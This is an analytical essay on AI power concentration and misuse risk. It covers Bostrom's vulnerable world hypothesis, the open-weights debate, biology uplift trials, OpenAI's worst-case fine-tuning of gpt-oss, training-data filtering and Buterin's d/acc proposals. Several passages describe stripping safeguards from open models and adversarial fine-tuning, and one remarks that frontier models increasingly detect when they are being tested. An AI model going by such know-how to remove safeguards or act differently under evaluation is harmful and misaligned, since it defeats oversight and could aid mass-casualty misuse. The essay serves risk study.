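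| Sole holder's yearly chance of seizing power | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1 million | p = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 32 | 316 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 32 | 316 | 3,162 |

The answer varies a thousandfold across these guesses, all of which are defensible. Nobody can measure p for a system that does not exist yet, or t for a kind of takeover that has never happened. How a small group might carry out such a takeover is a separate question, which matters most for proposals to build AGI in a single project.

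Even the t/N term is a guess. Ten companies that all obey one government do little to restrain that government. If many developers race and the winner can still seize power, extra developers provide no protection, and having only one developer is best.

The formula also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad, although devastation in Bostrom's sense could leave 85% of people alive to rebuild, while a lasting tyranny by definition does not end. Somebody who thinks tyranny is ten times worse should multiply t by ten, which roughly triples the best number of holders.

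These numbers support having several developers much more strongly than giving AGI to everyone. Having ten holders already removes 90% of the risk of a takeover, so most of the protection comes from the first few rivals. If t is 1%, a million holders would be best only if p were one in 100 trillion. An advocate of open weights could answer that ten large companies might collude but a million users could not, so the risk of tyranny stays high until there are very many holders. That is possible, but downloading a model does not give anyone the chips to resist such companies.

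### Policing and world government

Bostrom finds several milder remedies insufficient. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is worthwhile, but may only delay the danger.

Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. If a new weapon lets one person kill a million people, it is about as likely to let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. The number of attackers needed for devastation is therefore uncertain by several powers of ten, so halving the number available would rarely prevent it. By the same reasoning, reducing the number of AGI holders from a million to half a million would matter little, but reducing it to ten could matter a great deal.

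That leaves the two gaps in the present world order, policing and global governance. For policing, Bostrom describes a system he deliberately gave an Orwellian name, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

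Global governance would address dangers that policing can't. Even a state that watches its citizens closely can use its own weapons, and if a single state refused to watch its citizens, somebody could make a deadly pathogen there. Bostrom says that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on all other states would be enough for the purposes of the hypothesis.

This remedy would let many people keep a dangerous technology, provided that somebody watched them all, but control over how they used it would be more concentrated than it has ever been.

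Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling everyone a DNA-making machine. Closed AI models work in much the same way. Monitoring a few suppliers would intrude far less on privacy than a Panopticon, but it works only while the machine is hard to build or copy.

### Bostrom's own doubts

Bostrom admits that better surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, the result could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

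A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, but clear evidence of a black ball might come only days or hours before the first attack. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch the system on. To make that harder, the system might run only with permission from each of several independent parties. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis, and that even a net increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

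Some critics overlook Bostrom's own doubts about his remedies. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* described the remedies as a one-size-fits-all antidote, and a commenter replied that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance and global government. Bostrom says the hypothesis is a reason in favour of these remedies, but does not say whether they would be desirable overall.

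### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He wrote that he had yet to see any data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg had also found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

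This is a good reason to doubt that the world has been getting steadily more vulnerable, but the hypothesis does not require a steady trend. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an experienced weapons expert, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would think it impossible until they had learned a lot of chemistry. Yet one spark and a little oxygen might burn the whole surface. He has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows why a long safe history is weak evidence of safety. This also makes the hypothesis very hard to test, as he acknowledges. He calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and thinks many people assume it without an argument. For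 AI, trials of whether models help unskilled people with biology are more informative than either of Nielsen's examples.

Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law." People can imagine unlikely disasters that more government would have caused, as well as ones it would have prevented. Bostrom said little about disasters caused by government because he thought people already knew about them. Hanson replied that anyone who looks for new benefits of government in the future should look equally hard for new dangers. He is right, and Bostrom's AI police are one such danger.

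In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would decide what protecting humanity requires. They fear that a global security elite would pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković thinks they misunderstand Bostrom, who would increase surveillance only in proportion to the threat. But someone would still have to judge how large the threat is, and those who run the surveillance would have a motive to exaggerate it. Bostrom's remark about a dominant superpower also gives Hobson and Corry good reason for concern.

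Ćirković instead objects that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. Oppression might radicalize more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance, which would radicalize still more.

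The strength of the objection that surveillance would create more attackers depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stopped 999 of every 1,000 attacks, the number of attackers would have to grow a thousandfold to cancel the benefit. If it stopped only half, the number would only have to double. The objection is therefore strongest against a state with enough surveillance to enrage people but too little to stop their attacks, and any real system would probably pass through that stage.

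Ćirković would rather reduce radicalization and map possible technologies in advance, so that people can avoid developing black-ball technologies. A good map might help, but it would also show the apocalyptic residual where to look. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can itself spread dangerous information.

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be made compatible with freedom. He observes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most of its targets, but abuses have been rarer than he would have predicted in 2000. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberties while detecting catastrophic threats. He sees plenty of room for improvement because past systems had little outside oversight and rarely divided the work among people with different motives. The comparison with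 Apple is only partly reassuring, because Apple has competitors and answers to courts, while a system that must catch every attacker in the world could not let people switch to another provider.

Better surveillance might reduce the risk of tyranny as well as increase it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI surveillance could expose coup plotters, not just bioterrorists. Such surveillance works against plotters outside the system, but not against the people who run it. The same paper warns that a global government that had no rival states and used AI to entrench itself could keep its constitution for an extremely long time.

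*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), citing Bostrom, still lists as an open question how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable. It adds that if an American national project to build advanced AI succeeded, people could leave this question to future superintelligent systems. By then, whoever controlled the project might already have the power that the answer was supposed to limit.

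## Meta's Llama and the tests of open weights

The danger of a million people having a technology depends on how likely each of them is to cause a disaster with it. In 2019 Bostrom could only guess at that chance. Companies have since published the weights of capable language models, and researchers have run experiments to try to measure one factor in it, called uplift, which is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model over existing tools. Most of these researchers have studied biology, because an engineered disease is the most likely way for a few people to kill millions.

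### How Llama reached the public

In early 2023, Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. Somebody soon leaked them to the public. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) recounts that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about the release. In July, Meta itself publicly released the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

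Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. Any government or large company could have paid that, so withholding the weights would mainly have kept such models from people with less money.

In a July 2024 essay quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg wrote that open release would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued on X in October 2023 that if regulators eliminated open AI, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control what everybody reads and sees online.

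Meta also had a business reason for openness. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, notes that a company that gives away a model can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Zuckerberg's argument could still be right, but Meta's support for openness could end when the business reason did. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his essay of the year before. Ben Brooks, writing in AI Frontiers, criticized recent moves by Meta and OpenAI and warned of a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot inspect or change the systems they depend on.

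By August 2026 Zuckerberg was arguing for openness again. He warned that everyone else would be worse off if control of superintelligence became too concentrated (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta also signed that month's industry letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, and said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". According to Astral Codex Ten, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's support may soon exclude most of the models the letter defends.

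### Howard's case against licensing

The fullest argument for open weights came from outside Meta, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* by Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches AI programming for free. Howard was responding to "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing the most capable models and ways to enforce them, including licences. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard thought these measures would create the kind of power they were supposed to protect people from.

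Howard starts from the fact that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never help to do harm. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore restrict people to a limited service, such as ChatGPT, instead of the model itself. But people who hold the full model can study it, change it and use it to build better ones, so they will pull further ahead of everybody else. Anyone who wants power will then try to train a model, steal one, or get a job at a company that has one. Howard expected that the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, and that companies would try to capture it.

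Howard would instead regulate what people do with AI. People who use it to do harm would be liable, and those who connect it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass a safety check. If machines that make DNA could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen, he would secure all such machines. He admits this would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller and less intrusive than restricting all the world's computers.

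Howard is persuasive about who benefits from licences. But his argument also implies that if the full model is vastly more powerful than the restricted service, releasing it gives that power to attackers too. He answers that defenders could use the same AI to find the weak points first. They would still have to fix them, though, and an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has secured yet.

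Like Goertzel and Pitt, he claimed that limits on development were impossible to enforce. He argued that volunteers could train large models together on home gaming computers. This has not happened at the frontier, where training still takes large data centers that a government could license without searching people's homes.

Howard has kept his position. In June 2026 he criticized Anthropic for using its best model for frontier research while, as he put it, undermining others who tried to do the same. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that a company with the best model that wants everyone to slow down should make sure its own staff can't use it. Anthropic's later promise to wait 14 days before using new models for such research is a small step toward this. Howard himself does not want a slowdown, and wants AI that improves AI to be open to as many people as possible.

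### Why Seger and colleagues would withhold some models

Seger and colleagues accepted that open-source software had done a great deal of good, and thought the models of 2023 probably did not pose the most extreme risks. They were concerned about later models, some of which they thought developers should not release, "at least not initially".

Open review helps secure ordinary software, but Seger and colleagues expect it to work much less well for AI models. Flaws in a model take a long time to understand and often have no simple repair. When the developer produces a better version, nobody can make users adopt it, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. People can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. For these reasons, Seger and colleagues expect the offense-defense balance to shift towards attackers as models improve.

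They also doubt that open weights spread power as much as Zuckerberg and Howard hope. They distinguish four things people mean by "democratizing" AI:

- **Development.** Outsiders can adapt an open model but seldom have the means to build the next one.
- **Use.** More people can shape a model to their needs. Yet people can benefit from a system they never touch, as when a few supervised researchers use AI to discover a drug that everyone can buy.
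- **Profits.** Users keep money they would otherwise have paid the developer, who may still gain in the long run from their unpaid improvements.
- **Governance.** Release does least for this one. A person who downloads a model gets no vote on what its developer builds next.

Seger and colleagues suggest other ways to reach the same goals, such as releasing a model in stages, giving researchers and auditors special access, and letting representative groups of citizens help make the largest decisions. These measures would give the public some control over developers, but they would leave the weights with a few companies, and a company or government that stopped listening to citizens would still have them. Open weights can't be taken back, so the public would keep access to them, but this also makes their release so risky.

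### The marginal-risk test

By early 2024 the two sides were arguing past each other. Critics of open release would show that a model could explain something dangerous, and defenders would reply that a search engine could too. Kapoor and colleagues, whose 25 authors included people at Meta and at Hugging Face, proposed to settle such arguments by asking about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology already allows. They set out six questions for any claim that open models make a particular harm more likely:

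1. Who would do the harm, how, and with what resources?
2. How much of it happens already, without open models?
3. What already protects people against it?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to it?
5. How easily could defenders respond to the addition?
6. What does the answer assume, and how uncertain is it?

They applied these questions to seven studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The exception was a study of computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. The study measured how common such images were before, examined existing laws and how websites detect such material, and traced most of the new images to one family of open models. The cybersecurity part of Seger's paper did poorly because it offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any attack and did not compare them with closed models or the internet.

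Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. They also did not conclude that open models are harmless. They judged that open image models had already added considerably to fake sexual pictures of real people, while open language models gave little extra help in finding software flaws. That last judgement was about the models of early 2024, and later cyberattacks have put it in doubt.

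The test improved the debate by making people say what they were comparing a model with. But somebody still has to decide what to do when there is no good evidence either way, as with biology in 2024. Defenders of openness tend to treat "nobody has shown a marginal risk" as permission to release, while critics think developers should first show a release is safe, since they can't undo it. Kapoor and colleagues said their framework can't be used to make this decision, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out the possibility of AI systems escaping human control.

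Developers have been slow to adopt the test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that testing before release has become harder because the most capable models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

### The early biology experiments

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described one of the six incomplete studies. Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. Each could use the web and two copies of Llama 2, one as Meta had released it and one without its safeguards. The participants were supposed to make their pretended intentions obvious, and 11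 did so consistently. The released copy nearly always refused to help, while the copy without safeguards nearly always tried to.

None of the participants found everything they would have needed, though one came close. The organizers could get each missing piece from the altered model themselves, but they already knew what to ask. They concluded that future open-weight models would give people the means to cause pandemics, however well developers had safeguarded the models.

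The experiment supports the part of this conclusion about safeguards, but not the rest. It had no group that used only the internet, so it can't show whether participants learned more from Llama 2 than they would have from a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and said their point was instead that a patient tutor makes a project feel feasible, so more people will attempt it. That is plausible, but they did not measure it either.

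Two studies published in 2024, one by the research institute RAND and the other by OpenAI, compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. As Kapoor and colleagues report, neither found that the models gave significantly more access to the information needed for a biological attack. Both studies tested how well people could find information and write plans, not whether they could carry out a plan in a laboratory.

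All three experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The RAND and OpenAI studies suggest that the models of the time were not much better than a search engine for this purpose, and Gopal and colleagues had worried more about later models. Developers stopped relying on such results in 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it "could not rule out" that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. Both companies called this a precaution, and neither had a trial showing that its model enabled people to do laboratory work they could not do without it.

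### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research group Active Site ran such a trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

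The participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus, but used a harmless one. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The main question was how many would complete the three central tasks:

| | With AI and the internet | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
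| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Nearly everyone failed, and AI made no detectable difference to the failure rate. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, however, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. In the easiest of the central tasks, keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

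The participants' experience helps explain the result. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong answers in the hardest planning task, and beginners could not tell. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

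This is roughly what Goertzel and Pitt would have predicted in 2012, when they argued that published science does little for people who can't turn it into a working device. It also counts against anyone who infers danger directly from a model's test scores, since these models already beat experts on several written biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another study of beginners from 2026, used only written and programming tasks, so it can't tell us whether good answers lead to good laboratory work. (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 57 participants.)

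The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests, because so few participants succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Participants could not study outside their sessions, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A determined attacker would study in their own time and show the AI pictures. But an attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, none of which the trial tested. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies founded, but the funders had no authority over how the researchers ran the trial.

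Hong and colleagues tested closed models, but the result also applies to open ones after a delay. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that delay at six to twelve months, so open-weight models had probably caught up with the models in the trial by the summer of 2026. Open-weight models no stronger than those in the trial would add only modestly to the danger from beginners. But developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the models of late 2026.

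### OpenAI plays the attacker

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Developers of open models had usually tested how often a model refuses dangerous requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do after modifying it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the model further in biology and, separately, in hacking, and did not release the resulting versions.

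They compared the altered model with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and with the best open models from China. The relevant threshold was OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means a model gives beginners meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it.

In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored worse than o3 on all but one, which it led by a point. An outside group, SecureBio, found the two about equal on average, with gpt-oss three to five points ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The altered gpt-oss did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The training in hacking hardly helped. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even an attacker with OpenAI's training tools could not raise the model to "High".

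This was a much better test than counting refusals, and it is close to what Kapoor and colleagues had asked for. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and an attacker with more data or better tools might have got further. The researchers also compared an altered gpt-oss with unaltered open models. This overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the others, which is a safer error than understating it.

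Wallace and colleagues themselves identified a deeper problem with judging releases by marginal risk. Suppose every new open model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after ten releases an attacker is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. They therefore wanted developers to also consider the absolute level of danger. The same problem arises when a company compares an open model with closed ones, since the developer of a closed model can still cut off a suspicious user.

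The margin they found was also short-lived. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI announced that it would treat ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. If open models trail closed ones by no more than a year, some had probably matched ChatGPT Agent's general ability by the summer of 2026. This does not prove that any open model has crossed the biology threshold, since a model can be strong in general and weak in biology, but it does mean that a developer can no longer use the gpt-oss results to justify a new release.

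### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove a model's safeguards, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the open-source group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several small models from scratch. They trained some on an ordinary collection of text and others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, and filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

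The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on the removed subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train them on the missing material. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, whereas the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). That is still only about a two-thousandth of their original training text. A person who can run such training for an hour can probably run it for a week. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get, since a fairly harmless research dataset on these subjects had cost more than $200,000 to make.

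O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous material when somebody supplied it, though the researchers point out that a person who has already found the material gains less from the AI. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it is partly right. But a document that an expert can follow may be useless to a beginner until something explains it, and language models are good at explaining documents.

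OpenAI cut several biology sources in the training data of gpt-oss by about half, and the model still did as well in biology as a closed OpenAI model without those cuts. This is compatible with the earlier result if a model can learn a subject from half the documents but not from almost none. In that case, a developer who wants protection has to filter strictly, which may remove some knowledge that vaccine researchers need. The developer of a closed model can give that knowledge back only to users it trusts, which the developer of an open model can't do.

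Filtering training data is the most promising technical compromise in this dispute, because it would let people have the weights with less danger. It has been shown to work only in models far smaller than the frontier, and only with multiple-choice questions. It also depends on every developer of a capable open model doing it, since filtering by nine developers achieves little if a tenth releases a model trained on unfiltered data.

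### From a trial to a catastrophe

Trials can show whether a given model helps a given kind of person with a given task, and they have corrected some confident predictions. The risk of catastrophe also depends on how many people try, how much damage a success would do, and how well others could respond. Suppose that 1,000 people try to start a pandemic over a decade, and that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The chance of at least one success is about 1%. If AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 1.4%. If it also leads twice as many people to try, as Gopal and colleagues feared, the chance rises to 2.8%.

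These numbers are invented, but they show why "modest uplift" in a trial may have large consequences. If the pandemic would kill 100 million people, even the smaller increase would mean an average of 400,000 extra deaths per decade. Researchers can't measure such a small chance directly, because they would need about 100,000 participants to see a single success. They have to study easier tasks and assume that the help carries over to harder ones.

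They have also studied mostly beginners, who may be the wrong people to worry about. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to make a certain virus. Hong and colleagues think AI may help trained people more, because they can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. If so, a model that doesn't help undergraduates could still be dangerous if an embittered scientist used it.

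None of these experiments tests the claim by Zuckerberg, LeCun and Howard that open weights keep power from concentrating, and it is hard to imagine one that could. The evidence about misuse will therefore always look more precise than the evidence about concentrated power, but that alone doesn't justify giving it more weight.

Trials of closed models could still warn the developers of open models what to expect, because closed models reach each level of ability first. But trials are currently too slow for this. Hong and colleagues published their results almost eight months after the first session, and Epoch AI estimates that the best open models now trail closed ones by about four months.

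## Buterin's proposal to favour defence

The many-actors calculation gives such high risks partly because it assumes that people who hold a dangerous technology add nothing to defence. Vitalik Buterin wants to strengthen defence by developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. He co-founded Ethereum, a network of independent computers that keep a shared financial record no company controls. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called his proposal "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. He meant it as a more selective version of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up technology in general.

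### Why he trusts neither one AI nor many

Buterin fears that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and that a few people could use AI to rule permanently. He explains the second fear with the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Despots have always had limited attention and have had to rely on local officials, so their opponents could find somewhere to regroup, but AI could watch everybody at once. When Buterin wrote, OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country.

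He therefore distrusts plans to entrust AGI to a single body, and found that his readers did too. In nine small polls, he asked whether people would prefer one group to monopolize advanced AI for ten years or everyone to wait ten years for it. The possible monopolists included a company, a government and a multinational body. Waiting won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one. People who answer Buterin's polls are not a representative sample of the public, but the result counts against the idea that people would accept a monopoly if the right group held it.

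Unlike Musk and Altman in 2015, Buterin does not expect many AIs to keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers try to prevent any one program from running more than half of the network. The leading program's share fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked at it. If AI can improve itself, the strongest system may pull ahead quickly, and once AIs are more powerful than people, nobody will be able to restore the balance. He thinks people might end up as the AIs' pets even if the balance held.

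Buterin's alternative rests on the claim that where defence is easy, people can protect themselves without a powerful ruler. He attributes part of Switzerland's freedom to its mountains and contrasts them with the open steppes of Eurasia. Where attack is easy, he expects constant fighting and then rule by the strongest. In *d/acc* (2025) he applied this argument to people who want to decentralize AI without improving defence. They may avoid the dictator they fear, but in a world full of threats somebody else can offer protection and then stay in power. Misuse can thus lead to tyranny, a link that neither side of the debate had paid much attention to. A frightened population might accept something like Bostrom's "freedom tags", which Buterin quotes as an example of what he wants to avoid.

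### The technologies he would speed up

| Area | Some of the defences Buterin names |
|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biology | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, tests of wastewater for new diseases, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make |
| Computers | Secure chips in phones, programs that run in isolation from one another, mathematical proofs that code is correct |
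| Information | Prediction markets, and Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X when people of different political views find them helpful |

The biological defences are the most important for catastrophic risk. The 2025 essay describes an imagined pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months. In this scenario, most buildings already filter their air, and 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket device detects the virus and stay home when they test positive.

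Such partial measures can shrink an outbreak when combined. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters stop half of those infections, the average falls to 1.5. If 60% of infected people also stay home and infect nobody, it falls to 0.6, and the outbreak shrinks. The same measures would not stop a disease as contagious as measles, which can spread from one person to twelve. Each person would still infect 2.4 others on average, and the outbreak would keep growing.

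Filters also address part of Sotos's objection about engineered diseases, since they work against an airborne virus that nobody has identified yet. They would do nothing against a disease that spreads through food or water.

### Liability and an emergency brake

Buterin found the criticism from safety researchers most compelling. They argued that if powerful AI were fifty years away, people could build all these defences first. But if AGI were three years away and superintelligence another three, people would also have to slow the dangerous work down. The 2023 essay had offered no definite way to do that, so the 2025 essay considered two.

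The milder one is legal liability. Buterin would start with users, because they decide what a model does. Making them liable would encourage developers to build tools that follow a person's intentions instead of AIs that act on their own. Since many users could not pay for a catastrophe, he would also let victims sue the companies that develop a model or offer it as a service. He suggests making owners of equipment liable too if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or power company would then have a reason to secure its computers before an attack.

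Liability deters only people who have something to lose, so it would not stop someone who wants to destroy civilization. No court could compensate the victims of a pandemic that killed a hundred million people. Making equipment owners liable partly avoids the deterrence problem because it relies on their caution rather than the attacker's. Buterin admits that none of these rules would restrain the world's militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence.

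If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI machine would contain a secure chip that shut it down unless it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so the three bodies could not stop one country and let another continue. Home computers would be exempt.

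A 90% cut in the world's AI computing power would undo about two years of growth at the 2025 rate, and a 99% cut about four. Capability would fall back less, because researchers would still have their newer algorithms. But Buterin thinks one year of work in a wartime spirit could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

The brake is in tension with Buterin's dislike of central control, since any of the three bodies could stop nearly all large-scale AI by refusing to sign. But such a body could not use AI to dominate anyone, which makes it much less dangerous than a sole developer of AGI. Machines sold without the secure chip would keep running even if a body refused to sign, so governments would have to agree on the scheme years before they needed it. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally than have one country race ahead and impose limits on the rest.

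Buterin regards both measures as temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. They are worthwhile only if defence can catch up in the meantime.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, as AI may allow them to do more easily. In their example of a border wall, an attacker can walk around half a wall, so a complete one is much more than twice as useful. More investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when investment is low, because the defence still has gaps to exploit, and the defender when investment is high enough to close them.

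Their model of software works in the same way. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them to exploit and the defender finds D of them to fix, each searching independently. The attacker can then use A × (N − D)/N flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds a share x, that comes to

100 · x · (1 − x).

At x = 0.1 the attacker finds 10 flaws and can use 9, because the defender has fixed one of them. At x = 0.5 the attacker finds 50 and can use 25. At x = 0.9 the attacker finds 90 but can again use only 9, because the defender has fixed the other 81. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

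This is less reassuring than it sounds, because one open flaw may be enough for an attack. When both sides find 90% of the flaws, as many are open to attack as when both find 10%. The number falls to one only when both sides find about 99%.

It also matters who gets the better tools first. If the defender finds 90 of 100 flaws and the attacker finds 10% of the rest, the attacker has one flaw to exploit. If the rates are reversed, the attacker has 81. This favours giving defenders access to a strong model before anyone releases its weights. Advocates of open weights can reply that defenders whom the developer does not choose for early access may face the reversed rates.

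The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If programmers add them faster than defenders find them, defenders never catch up. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, perhaps because they use similar AI models, the defender does better than the formula implies, since it fixes the flaws the attacker would have used.

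More investment does not always help the defender. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time, then on average two of ten missiles get through, and 20 of a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever put enough interceptors in the sky to change this. They left attacks with pathogens for later research, so their result does not support Buterin's hopes for biology.

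*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that working out whether the balance favours attack or defence is probably not very useful, because the goal in either case is to push it further towards defence. Buterin takes the same approach, which makes sense for somebody deciding what to build. But a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights still needs to know whether the release would help attackers or defenders more.

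### When publishing helps the defender

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examines that decision for AI research. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and could not have discovered it themselves. Publication helps defenders only if the knowledge is new to them, a good defence exists, and they can get that defence to everyone who needs it.

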